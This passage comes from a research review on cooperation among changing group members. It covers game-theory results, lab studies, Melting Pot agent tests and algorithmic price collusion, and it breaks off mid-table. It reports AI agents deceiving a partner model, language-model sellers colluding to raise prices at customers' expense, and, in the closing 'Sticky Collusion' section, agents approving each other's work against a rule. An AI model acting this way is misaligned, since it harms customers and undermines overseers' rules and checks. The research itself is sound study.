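The designer of such a population could let players recognise one another. Each player could then play a separate game with every partner, cooperating until that partner defects and defecting against it from then on. A committed defector would exploit each rational player only once, and the rational players would keep cooperating with one another.

This works only if the same two players meet often enough. With the usual payoffs, the discount factor must be at least 0.85 in a population of 12 and 0.998 in one of 1,000. If the discount factor is the chance that the game continues after each round, the game in the larger population must last about 500 rounds on average. Contagious punishment could work in that population with an average of eight or nine rounds, but only if no player is committed to defecting.

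An earlier working paper, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), finds that even when players know each other's identities, cooperation remains impossible if the expected length of the game is short compared with the square root of the population. Communities could divide into smaller groups, but their members would miss out on gains from dealing with outsiders.

*Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) studies groups that can reward or punish particular players. Even so, when some players never contribute to a public good, large groups cannot sustain voluntary contributions if they can only reward contributors, but they can if they are able to penalize those who don't contribute.

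The designer could also remove the uncertainty about how many players are committed. Suppose everyone knows that a population of 100 contains exactly three committed defectors, and a public counter shows the number of defections after each round. Rational players could agree to cooperate as long as the counter shows three and to defect forever if it shows four. A cooperator would earn about 2.9 per round on average, compared with 1 if everyone defected, so a moderately patient player would have good reason not to be the fourth defector. This example is not from the paper, but it shows why the theorem's limit disappears when the number is known exactly. However, one mistake would end cooperation, and every newcomer of unknown type would bring back some of the uncertainty.

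### What people do in groups of strangers

*Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009) tested anonymous matching in the laboratory. Participants played in groups of four, with random pairings within the group each round. After each round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing. The payoffs were 30, 25, 10 and 5 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

In the first round, 73.5% of participants cooperated when they knew nothing about their partners, 70.5% when they saw the current partner's past choices without an identity, and 87% when they saw both past choices and identities. Cooperation in this last condition stayed higher than in the other two throughout the 30 rounds that Guilfoos and Pape later analysed. Compared with no information, seeing past choices without identities didn't increase cooperation at first, but it was associated with somewhat more cooperation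 after the first five to ten rounds.

Camera and Casari conclude that people can sustain cooperation even when anonymous. But people don't seem to do it the way Kandori described. In a follow-up experiment, *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies* (2012), Camera, Casari and Bigoni found that permanent retaliation described individual play poorly and that participants used widely different strategies.

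Duffy and Xie tested the contagious rule more directly by programming it into robots. Each population had 12 members, and after each round the game continued with a probability of 75%. The researchers told participants exactly how the robots would behave. They varied how many players met in each match, keeping the payoff for full cooperation at 1, and how much a player gained by defecting:

| Players in a match | Gain from defecting | Humans among the 12 | Human cooperation rate |
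|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 36% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 44% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 42% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 6% and 10% (two sessions) |

People who played alone with robots cooperated more in larger matches. This agrees with the theory, because a defection seen by five others spreads through 12 players much faster than a defection seen by one. It is also consistent with Kandori's result, in which the population grows but players still meet in pairs. "Group size" can therefore mean either the number of players who meet at once or the number in the whole population, and the two have opposite effects.

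The last two rows are more relevant to changes in membership. Replacing robots with people did not change the game or the equilibrium conditions, but cooperation almost disappeared. Duffy and Xie attribute this to strategic uncertainty, or not knowing which strategy the others will choose. Participants could trust the robots to start by cooperating but had no such assurance about other people. The lowest rates come from only four populations, and each kept the same members throughout, so the experiment does not show what happens when strangers join a group that already cooperates.

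### Adding players while holding key payoffs fixed

In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) studied strategic uncertainty in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Unlike in the other experiments, group members stayed together for a whole game. They could change their choice at any moment and saw how many others were cooperating, but not who. Each game lasted a minute on average, and the researchers reshuffled the groups between games.

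Their payoffs avoid the confusion that usually comes with adding players. In the basic version, with *x* as the share of the other members who cooperate, the payoffs are

payoff of a cooperator = 6 + 8x

payoff of a defector = 10 + 8x

Whatever the group size, each member gets 14 if all cooperate and 10 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 18 and a lone cooperator gets 6. If any defection triggers permanent defection, cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in groups of every size when the discount factor is at least 1/2.

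Cooperation still fell with each increase in group size, from 57.2% in pairs to 13.2% in groups of nine. These averages include two versions with harsher payoffs. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the 21 games, while larger groups did not.

This happens because a group needs every member to choose the cooperative strategy. If each of the others does so with a probability of 90%, a player in a pair has a 90% chance of a cooperative partner, but a player in a group of nine has only a 43% chance that all eight others will cooperate. Suppose players choose between always defecting and cooperating until someone defects. With the basic payoffs and the expected length of these games, the researchers' formula implies that cooperating is the better choice in a pair if the partner has at least a 0.2% chance of cooperating. In a group of nine, each of the others must have about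 a 45% chance of cooperating.

This is good evidence that size can reduce cooperation without changing the incentive to defect from a cooperative group. But group size had no statistically significant effect in the version that gave a lone defector the most, where cooperation was low to begin with. In separate sessions, participants could also choose any degree of cooperation between none and full. They cooperated much less, even though this option might have helped cautious players build trust gradually. The same people played in groups of different sizes, but each game began with a newly formed group, so no cooperating group gained members.

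### Fitting case-based decision theory to the results

Equilibrium theory has difficulty explaining how individuals arrive at these choices. Guilfoos and Pape tried to explain Camera and Casari's results with case-based decision theory, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1995. An agent values an action *a* by adding up its past results, with more weight on those from similar situations:

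value of a = Σ s(p, q) · [u(r) − H]

The sum covers every remembered case in which the agent took action *a*. Here *p* is the present situation, *q* the remembered one, *r* the result, u(r) its utility (in this study, the payoff) and *H* the aspiration level. The similarity s(p, q) is 1 when the two situations are identical and falls exponentially with the distance between them. The agent takes the action with the higher value, and an action with no remembered cases has a value of 0.

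For participants who knew nothing about their partners, Guilfoos and Pape describe a situation only by its round number. Suppose an agent with an aspiration level of 10.45 cooperated in round 1 and got 25, defected in round 2 and got 10, and cooperated in round 3 and got 5. In round 4, the values are

cooperate: 0.05 · (25 − 10.45) + 0.37 · (5 − 10.45) ≈ −1.3

defect: 0.14 · (10 − 10.45) ≈ −0.1

The agent defects, because its recent loss from cooperating outweighs the older success.

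For each condition, the researchers fitted the aspiration level and two parameters for forgetfulness, the chance that an agent stores a case and the chance that it recalls a stored case. They ran 1,000 simulated groups for each combination of values and kept the combination whose average cooperation rates came closest to the participants'. The fitted aspiration levels were 10.45 without information about partners, 15.15 with anonymous histories and 12.45 with histories and identities.

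All three estimates lie between the payoffs for mutual defection (10) and mutual cooperation (25). Guilfoos and Pape infer that people hope for cooperation but don't count on it. The evidence for this is weak in the first condition, because 10.45 is less than one standard error above 10. Still, the results fit well with the simulations of Izquierdo and colleagues, in which agents cooperated most when their aspiration level was just above the payoff for mutual defection.

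The case-based model followed the average cooperation rates more closely than Camera and Casari's own statistical model, with a mean squared error of 0.0009 against 0.0022, and it had far fewer parameters. But the comparison gives it an advantage, because Guilfoos and Pape chose its parameters to minimise this error, whereas the statistical model was designed to explain individual choices.

These agents are more forgiving than the case-based learners of Izquierdo and colleagues, which judge an action only by its latest payoff. Suppose an agent with an aspiration level of 10.45 and perfect memory has only ever cooperated. By the formula, one payoff of 5 after at least two rounds of mutual cooperation leaves the value of cooperating above 0, so the agent keeps cooperating. Two such payoffs in a row push that value below 0, and the agent tries defecting. In a group of four with one committed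 defector and two other cooperators, an agent would meet the defector twice in a row after about 12 rounds on average. A single defector could therefore still disrupt cooperation, but less abruptly.

Guilfoos and Pape predict that people would begin to cooperate more if the games lasted longer, especially when they can see anonymous histories. In simulations of 200 rounds, cooperation in that condition rose towards 100%, because the agents eventually reached mutual cooperation while their early bad experiences faded from memory. When the agents had perfect memory, cooperation recovered far too early to match the participants' behaviour. The prediction concerns longer games among the same four people. Guilfoos and Pape did not simulate larger groups, replacement players or committed defectors.

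## Deep reinforcement learning agents tested with unfamiliar partners

A few lines of arithmetic can show how a simple learner would respond to a newcomer or a committed defector. A deep reinforcement learning agent's policy is a neural network with too many parameters for that, so the practical way to find out how it treats unfamiliar partners is to test it with them. DeepMind released Melting Pot, a collection of video-game worlds built for such tests, in 2021 and expanded it in 2022.

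*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* illustrates the problem using the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and other companies' cars, and the share may change from day to day, so the cars have to drive well in both cases.

### How Melting Pot works

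Researchers train a group of agents in one game world, by any method and for as long as they like. They then freeze the agents' policies and place some of the agents in the same world, with the same map and rules but unfamiliar background players.

A scenario combines a world with a set of background players. Scenarios with a majority of trained agents test whether those agents still cooperate when a few strangers are present. When the trained agents are the minority, they have to fit in with an established group. In a control without strangers, copies of a single trained agent fill every place.

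The background players are trained agents too. Their designers reward them for particular events, such as cleaning or eating, and then write a short script that switches between the resulting behaviours. One such player cleans a river only while at least two others are cleaning.

The main score is the average payoff of the trained agents, excluding the background players, so a high score doesn't always indicate cooperation. In a two-player world called Coins, a player gets 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. An agent scores best by leaving its partner's coins alone if the partner reciprocates, but by taking every coin if the partner cooperates unconditionally.

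### Clean Up with three free-riders

In Clean Up, seven players earn one point for each apple they collect in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a nearby river, and apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, until they stop growing. Players can clean the river but must leave the orchard to do so, so each earns more by collecting apples while others clean. Players can also zap one another, which removes the target from the game for 50 steps.

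One scenario puts four trained agents with three players that eat apples and never clean. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that the four should all clean at the same time, so that apples grow faster than the free-riders can eat them.

The 2021 experiments tested three algorithms: A3C and V-MPO, which are general-purpose methods, and OPRE, which its designers made for games with several agents. In one version, each agent learned from its own payoff. In the other, which the researchers call prosocial, it learned from the group's average payoff. These are the scores for V-MPO in three social dilemmas:

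| Game world | Reward in training | With training partners | Copies of one agent | With strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Own payoff | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Clean Up | Group's average | 188.6 | 13.5 | 28.4 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | Own payoff | 16.3 | 16.3 | 16.2 and 15.9 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | Group's average | 65.7 | 65.9 | 24.5 and 13.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | Own payoff | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.0 to 33.3 |
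| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | Group's average | 18.6 | 18.3 | 3.4 to 13.8 |

The Clean Up score with strangers is for the scenario with three free-riders, assuming the scenario kept its number between the 2021 score and the 2022 description. The other two worlds had two and six scenarios with strangers. Each score comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

In Clean Up, the self-interested agents never learned to keep the river clean, and they earned nothing. The group-rewarded agents learned to clean it, but their average payoff was 85% lower with the three free-riders. Payoffs for the group-rewarded versions of A3C and OPRE fell by 91% and 74%, respectively.

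The control suggests that the free-riders were not the only cause. Seven copies of one agent earned only 13.5 each, with no strangers present. The trained agents had probably divided the work, so that some mostly cleaned and others mostly ate. A test scenario breaks up such a team, because it draws each trained player at random from the original seven and can draw the same one twice. If two of the seven had done all the cleaning, for example, four random draws would include neither of them 26% of the time. The scenario changes the membership of the cooperating group as well as adding defectors, and we can't separate the two effects from the score alone.

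It is also unclear from the score whether the four agents stopped cleaning or kept cleaning while the free-riders ate the apples. Stopping would be a failure of persistence, whereas continuing would mean that the free-riders exploited them.

The result is clearer in Commons Harvest, where apples stop growing back in a patch once someone has picked the last one, so everyone has to show restraint. Copies of one group-rewarded agent did as well as the original group (65.9 against 65.7), so these agents did not depend on a division of labour. With strangers, they earned 24.5 in one scenario and 13.4 in the other, and here the strangers do cause the loss. The self-interested agents earned about 16 with any partners because they had not learned to cooperate. Among themselves, they did worse than agents that moved at random, which earned 30.

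Unfamiliar partners can also raise agents' scores. When a single conditional cleaner joined six group-rewarded V-MPO agents in Clean Up, the six agents scored 250.5 each, more than they did in training.

Agents can also fail when their partners are familiar. To estimate the best possible score, the researchers also trained self-interested agents directly on each scenario, with the same background players as in the test. In Clean Up with three free-riders, these agents still earned 0.0, so even training with the test partners had not taught them to provide the public good.

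### Rewarding agents for the group's payoff

In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, eight players collect items that stand for cooperation or defection. When two players meet, the items they carry determine their payoffs. With all three algorithms, group-rewarded agents earned more than twice as much among themselves as self-interested agents did, but they earned less than self-interested agents in five of the six scenarios with strangers.

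*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* gives a plausible reason for similar losses in two other worlds. Group-rewarded agents learn only to cooperate, because nobody defects in their training group, and defectors can then exploit them. The reward probably adds to the problem, because an agent that learns from the group's average gets the same reward whichever member receives the payoff, and so has little reason to learn to defend its own share.

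By 2022, the suite had grown to more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios, and the researchers ran each training procedure three times. Self-interested agents again did better on average, but group-rewarded agents did best in several social dilemmas, including Clean Up, Commons Harvest: Open and, unlike in 2021, the prisoner's dilemma.

The ranking of the algorithms also changed. A3C, now called ACB, rose from last to first. Agapiou and colleagues think this is mainly because they added a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had in 2021. Such engineering details can evidently matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Agapiou and colleagues also warn that their normalised scores can mislead. In Coins, every algorithm appeared to do well because random play does so badly, but none had learned to cooperate.

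Some later studies use Melting Pot's environments without its tests with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, trains and evaluates agents only in the original games and gives them a single shared reward. High scores in such a study don't show how the agents would perform with unfamiliar partners.

### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 public contest based on the suite. Teams submitted agents for four worlds: Clean Up; an eight-player prisoner's dilemma; one in which players with different tastes decide which berries to plant; and one in which players claim territory. The organisers ranked 23 teams by their agents' average payoff in 51 held-out scenarios. Eight teams beat the best earlier algorithm.

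The winning entry followed hand-written rules and did no learning. Its designers wrote a separate set for each world, with a search algorithm for finding paths, a way to avoid zaps and a way to tell the entry's own agents from background players. They watched how the rules performed and kept adjusting them. Other successful teams used reinforcement learning with extra rewards for useful behaviour, such as cleaning. One team trained its agents on the sum of all their rewards and added background players to training after finding that the agents behaved badly without competitors.

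The organisers' analysis gives three reasons to doubt that the top entries had learned to cooperate with strangers. First, teams whose own agents earned a lot often left the background players badly off, especially if the agents followed hand-written rules. In one video, two agents from the same entry kill the only background player and then share the territory, so they cooperate with each other but not with the stranger. Second, the top two teams did very well in a few worlds and very badly in others. Third, the held-out scenarios resembled the 22 public ones more than the organisers had expected. Teams had also received scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios during a practice phase and could adjust their agents in response, so about a quarter of the final test was not new.

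A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), estimated how good each entry was at different kinds of cooperation, using the entry's results and labels describing what each scenario required. The top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required no cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries were better cooperators. These estimates depend on the quality of the labels, which Tešić and colleagues say need refining. But the estimates are consistent with the videos and with the low payoffs of the background players, so the contest ranking is a poor guide to which agents would keep cooperating in a mixed population.

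### COOPER: learning whom to trust

Melting Pot's agents know nothing about a stranger until they see it act. Reputation could give them a warning, as long as they learn how to use it. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm called COOPER for this purpose. Each agent keeps a private rating, from −1 to 1, of every other agent. In each round, it does the following:

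1. It combines its ratings with those of its neighbours in a social network.
2. It chooses an action based on its partner's rating and on how its neighbours rate it.
3. It updates its partner's rating, based on their last two encounters.

Neural networks carry out all three steps, and they learn only from the game's payoffs. Nobody tells the agents that cooperators deserve high ratings, or even that a high rating is good.

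The researchers placed one COOPER agent among nine programmed agents in a donation game with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3. It learned to cooperate with agents that played tit-for-tat and took reputation into account. In another test, all nine were what the paper calls defectors. COOPER kept cooperating with them until they cooperated in return, and the nine then began to cooperate with one another too.

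These "defectors" defect by default but cooperate with any partner whose rating is above 0.5. A partner's rating starts at 0 and rises by 0.25 with each cooperative act, so three acts are enough to make a defector cooperate, even without gossip. Those three acts reduce the agent's reward by 0.9. Any two agents meet only five or six times in an episode, so mutual cooperation in the remaining two or three meetings would recover at most 0.6. By this arithmetic, the agent gains overall only because gossip spreads its good rating to other partners, and it could not gain at all from partners that never cooperate.

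COOPER also learned alongside the agents it was tested with, so these experiments show that it can adapt to a group through training, but not how a trained COOPER agent would treat agents it had not trained with.

When all agents used COOPER, they cooperated 72.6% of the time in groups of 10, 39.8% in groups of 30 and 33.6% in groups of 60. Song and colleagues kept the number of meetings between any two agents about the same across group sizes, and suspect that gossip takes longer to spread through a larger network. The groups trained separately and for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may also have needed more training. In groups of 10, cooperation fell to 47% when agents could lie about ratings. It was only 38% when everyone began with the best possible rating instead of a neutral one. A group that admits newcomers would have to choose a starting rating for them, but the experiments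 did not include newcomers.

The rules that COOPER agents learned among themselves look easy to exploit. In a fully connected network, an agent lowers its partner's rating after cooperating with it and raises the rating after defecting. In the paper's simplified version of these rules, two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so each earns 0.2 every two rounds.

Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium, but they check only what happens if a player defects once and then returns to the rule. Under the rule as they state it, an agent's next move depends on its own last move, not its partner's. The COOPER agent would therefore keep cooperating every other round with a partner that always defects, and that partner would receive 0.5 every two rounds, more than twice what it would get by following the rule. In networks with a few well-connected hubs, the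 less connected agents learned to cooperate after every outcome except mutual cooperation, after which they sometimes defected, so a partner that always defects could exploit them in every round.

### Training with random strategies

If agents fail with strangers because they have only trained with one another, the obvious remedy is to train them with more varied partners. Pricing algorithms have the same problem when their policies fit a single rival. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that training with varied partners can also lead self-interested agents to start cooperating.

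Their agents played a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In half of the games the partner was another learner, and in the rest it was a fixed strategy with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents had to work out which kind of partner they had from the partner's moves. The network's memory let them adapt during a game without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning.

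With this training, the learners came to cooperate with one another. They ended in mutual defection if they met only other learners, or if the researchers told them at the start what kind of partner they had. The second result is surprising because recognising one's partner usually makes cooperation easier. But Weis and colleagues' explanation depends on agents adapting during the game, and an agent that has been told it is facing another learner doesn't have to adapt.

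It works through extortion. Their game has the payoffs of a donation game with a benefit *b* = 2 and a cost *c* = 1. Suppose a partner cooperates 60% of the time after the agent has cooperated and never after it has defected. An agent that always defects soon gets 0 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0.6 · 2 − 1 = 0.2. An adaptable agent will therefore cooperate, although its partner then gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. If two such extortionists meet, cooperation soon stops and both get 0. But each one's degree of reciprocity, 0.6, is above the threshold of *c*/*b* = 0.5, so the other can gain by cooperating more.

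Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent's strategy within a game and find the best response. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. With one of the two learning algorithms, the extortionist scored about 1.25 per round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation, which left at most 0.5 for the other agent. Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other, and both became more cooperative, but with the same algorithm some of these pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

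The frozen agent is the clearest test of whether meeting varied partners protects an agent from unfamiliar ones. It had met many strategies that based each move only on the previous round, and it responded well to new ones of that kind. But it had no defence against a different kind of partner, one that had learned to manipulate it.

The agents from the mixed training had at least met other learners, but the researchers did not freeze these agents and train a new opponent against them, so it is unknown whether their cooperation can be exploited. Early in the mixed training, the agents mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat. A self-interested agent should do this, but it means they would probably take advantage of a newcomer that cooperated unconditionally.

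### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of partners. They first trained several open language models with ordinary reinforcement learning, each playing against itself. Every model became greedy in all three of the study's games, even though some had started out fairly cooperative.

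The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with Advantage Alignment. This method reinforces actions that also benefit the agent's partner if the agent has recently been doing better than expected, and discourages them if it has been doing worse. This pushes the agent towards rewarding good treatment and punishing bad. Training also requires the partner's payoffs, but the finished agent does not need them. The agent trained against its current self and stored earlier versions.

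In the most complex game, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide coins in each round. Each holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and coins are worth ten times as much to the one with the winning hand. The agents exchange messages and then each propose how much to take. Both do best in the long run if they are honest and the coins always go to whoever values them more. These are the average rewards per round:

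| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | Itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Defector | Defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The researchers trained the cooperators and defectors separately, the cooperators on the sum of both players' rewards and the defectors on only their own rewards. Against a defector, the Advantage Alignment agent earned almost as much as a second defector would have. With a cooperator, it took somewhat more than its share. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated with an unconditional cooperator, and a committed defector exploited it only in the first round.

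Piche and colleagues also froze their agent and trained a new learner against it, as Weis and colleagues had done. This time the new learner found no way to exploit the frozen agent and learned to cooperate. A learner trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI set to reason only briefly, did learn to exploit it. One of its tactics was to tell the larger model, falsely, that scissors beat rock.

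This is the best evidence so far that a frozen agent can both cooperate and resist exploitation when it meets partners from outside its training. But two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three runs with the same settings on a model from another family failed.

### Is variety enough?

Piche and colleagues also trained agents with the store of earlier versions but without Advantage Alignment. Every run produced greedy agents, which earned 1.0 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 2.96 for agents trained with the full method. Removing only the store of earlier versions greatly reduced rewards in one of the three games, from 111 to 83, but made no large difference in the other two.

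Varied partners led to cooperation in one study but not in the other, probably because the partners varied in different ways. Some random strategies reward cooperation and many do not, so an agent gains by telling them apart. The earlier versions of an agent that is becoming greedy are all stages of the same decline, and few of them are likely to reward cooperation consistently. Reciprocators are uncommon among random strategies too. If the strategies reacted only to the partner's last move, one in eight would have a degree of reciprocity above 0.5, the level at which cooperating becomes worthwhile in the game of Weis and colleagues.

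Even the right kind of variety has been shown to produce cooperation only among agents trained in the same way. A stricter test would leave one type of partner out of training, such as extortionists or agents that cooperate only after several others have, and introduce it afterwards. Melting Pot's background players would suit this test. Its larger groups would too, because Weis and colleagues and Piche and colleagues studied only pairs, where reciprocity is easier.

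## Replacing a partner in algorithmic collusion

Sellers collude when they cooperate to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Each could win customers by undercutting the others, but all earn less if everyone does so. Anyone who wants to end collusion needs to know whether replacing one seller would be enough, so research on collusion includes some of the most direct tests of turnover.

### How Q-learners come to keep prices high

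Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. The sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to make, and a lower price attracts more customers but not all of them. If both sellers cared only about the current round, they would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93. With only these two prices to choose from, the sellers would face a prisoner's dilemma. The study's demand formula gives a seller these profits per round:

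| | The other charges 1.93 | The other charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.93** | 0.34 (R) | 0.12 (S) |
| **Seller charges 1.47** | 0.37 (T) | 0.22 (P) |

The actual sellers chose among 15 prices. Each observed both prices from the previous round, which gives 225 possible states. The sellers explored often at first and almost never by the end. Calvano and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs and stopped nearly every run once neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds.

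The pairs' profits averaged 85% on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Sellers that had no memory of past prices, or that maximized only the current round's profit, earned little more than the competitive profit.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller typically responded with about 1.54, however large the cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that cut its price lost more in the following rounds than it had gained from the cut. The researchers interpret this as punishment followed by forgiveness. The sellers never learned to punish forever, probably because early exploration would soon have triggered the punishment and trapped them in it.

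### More sellers

The average profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Part of this decline may have occurred because learning is harder in a larger group. The Q-table grows from 3,375 entries with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, but exploration faded as fast as it did with two. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more and learn in smaller steps, the gain rose to nearly 75%.

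In another experiment, one seller entered and left at random while all the sellers were learning, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. The profit gain fell below 60%, and punishments became milder. The same seller kept returning, so this result shows how well agents learn when membership is unstable, but not how they treat a seller they have never met.

Language models also keep prices high without being instructed to. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two to five sellers the same open model and told each to maximise its long-run profit. They report that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five.

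These percentages exaggerate the decline, because they compare every group with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Competition between more sellers would push the price lower. If the larger markets had the same costs and demand settings as the two-seller market, the comparison should look like this:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for two sellers | Competitive price for this number | Increase over the competitive price for this number |
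|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.47 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.47 | 1.31 | 15% |

By this calculation, four sellers raised prices by as large a percentage as two did, but they took 542 rounds to settle instead of 195. Five sellers had not settled after 1,000 rounds. The last row gives the cheapest seller's price at that point.

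The choice of model can matter more than the number of sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers. Groups of Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, Gemini groups 72% and DeepSeek groups 24%. GPT groups captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

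When Lee mixed the models, markets that included Gemini were more collusive than markets where each of the same models competed only against copies of itself. But Gemini tended to set the highest prices and earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini lowered its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts.

Collusion can also survive one member taking advantage of it. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce. The four largest restricted output, which raised the price, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than it would have under competition. All five still profited from the higher price, much like the three contributors and the free-rider in the public goods game. The result comes from three runs, and the free-rider was too small to do much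 damage.

### New rivals for trained sellers

None of these language-model groups lost a member after the group had begun to collude. Calvano and colleagues tested this with Q-learners by splitting up trained pairs and matching the sellers with new rivals. The sellers could keep learning but no longer explored. Their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below the original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. It recovered fully when exploration was turned back on.

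In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) stopped the sellers from learning and then paired them with rivals from other training runs. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so each new rival had learned in the same way in an identical market. Collusion disappeared and did not return however long the sellers played, and they earned about the competitive profit on average. When the sellers could learn again, they eventually restored a fairly high level of collusion, but Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt that a real firm could wait that long.

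The largest test, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), used 1,024 pairs and gave a similar result. On a price index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.669 with the original partners to 0.134 across 2,000 new pairings of frozen sellers.

The index fell just as far, to 0.138, when the two sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. So the fall did not happen simply because the sellers were used to different prices, with a seller expecting 1.85 treating a rival charging 1.78 as a defector. If both sellers in each old pair had always charged exactly the same price, the new pair would keep charging it too, provided it started there. From any other combination of prices, the new pair may not get back to the high price, because each seller learned its way back with one particular partner,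 and a new partner responds differently at each step.

This happens because the sellers explore less as training goes on. Late in training, a pair visits only a few of the 225 states, so most entries in each Q-table reflect old or scarce experience. A new rival soon takes the seller into states that the original pair had stopped visiting or had rarely visited.

Keppo and colleagues also paired trained Q-learners with a language model. These pairs never settled on a stable high price within 1,000 rounds. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner was frozen and 8% above when it kept learning. But two language models of different sizes raised prices almost as much as two identical ones, though they took more than twice as long.

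Eschenbaum and colleagues found a way to make collusion survive a new rival. They let each seller observe only its own last price, not its rival's. In some versions of the market, the sellers still learned to charge high prices, and these prices hardly changed when the sellers faced new rivals. But once its learning stops, such a seller charges the same sequence of prices whatever its rival does. This is why its prices survive a change of rival, but it also means that a new rival could undercut it forever.

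### Did the sellers learn to punish?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that Q-learners had not learned a reciprocal rule, such as tit-for-tat, that punishes price cuts. A rule like that would work with any stranger that used the same rule, so if Q-learners had learned one, we might expect some of their cooperation to carry over to new partners.

They reproduced the price war that follows a forced price cut, but found that a forced increase usually set off a similar one. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, play returned to the same price or cycle of prices from every possible state. Because these pairs would have returned after any disturbance, a return to high prices after a cut is weak evidence of forgiveness. They also matched the trained sellers with a programmed rival that kept its price high until someone undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. 77% of the sellers undercut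 it within four rounds.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices even further before raising them again. The researchers argue that punishment would produce this further drop, but a mere drift back to stable prices would not.

Both studies found that a one-round price cut is rarely profitable when the original partners are together. It was unprofitable in 92% of the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested. But they also calculated the best long-term plan against each frozen partner, and it would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. The original partners thus had some protection against each other's brief price cuts, but not against a rival that could work out a better long-term plan, though neither partner tried such a plan after exploration ended.

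### Replacing a language-model colluder

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests whether collusion between language-model agents is equally tied to a partner. Two agents each complete a small coding task, then decide whether to approve the other's work. A rule allows approval only on the basis of the complete record of that work, but the agents cannot send complete records, so following the rule means rejecting everything. Agents earn points when their verdicts match whether the work was correct. Approving usually earns points, so many pairs start to approve work on the basis of summaries. Cahyono calls an episode collusive if both agents approve.

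Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued from that point several times, changing one factor each time. The study used 15 saved histories for each of three models. To replace an agent, Cahyono wiped its memory, so that a fresh copy of the same model took over under the same name. The main results cover up to five episodes after the replacement:

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
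|---|---|---|---|
| Without reward: remaining colluder approves | 73% | 99% | 56% |
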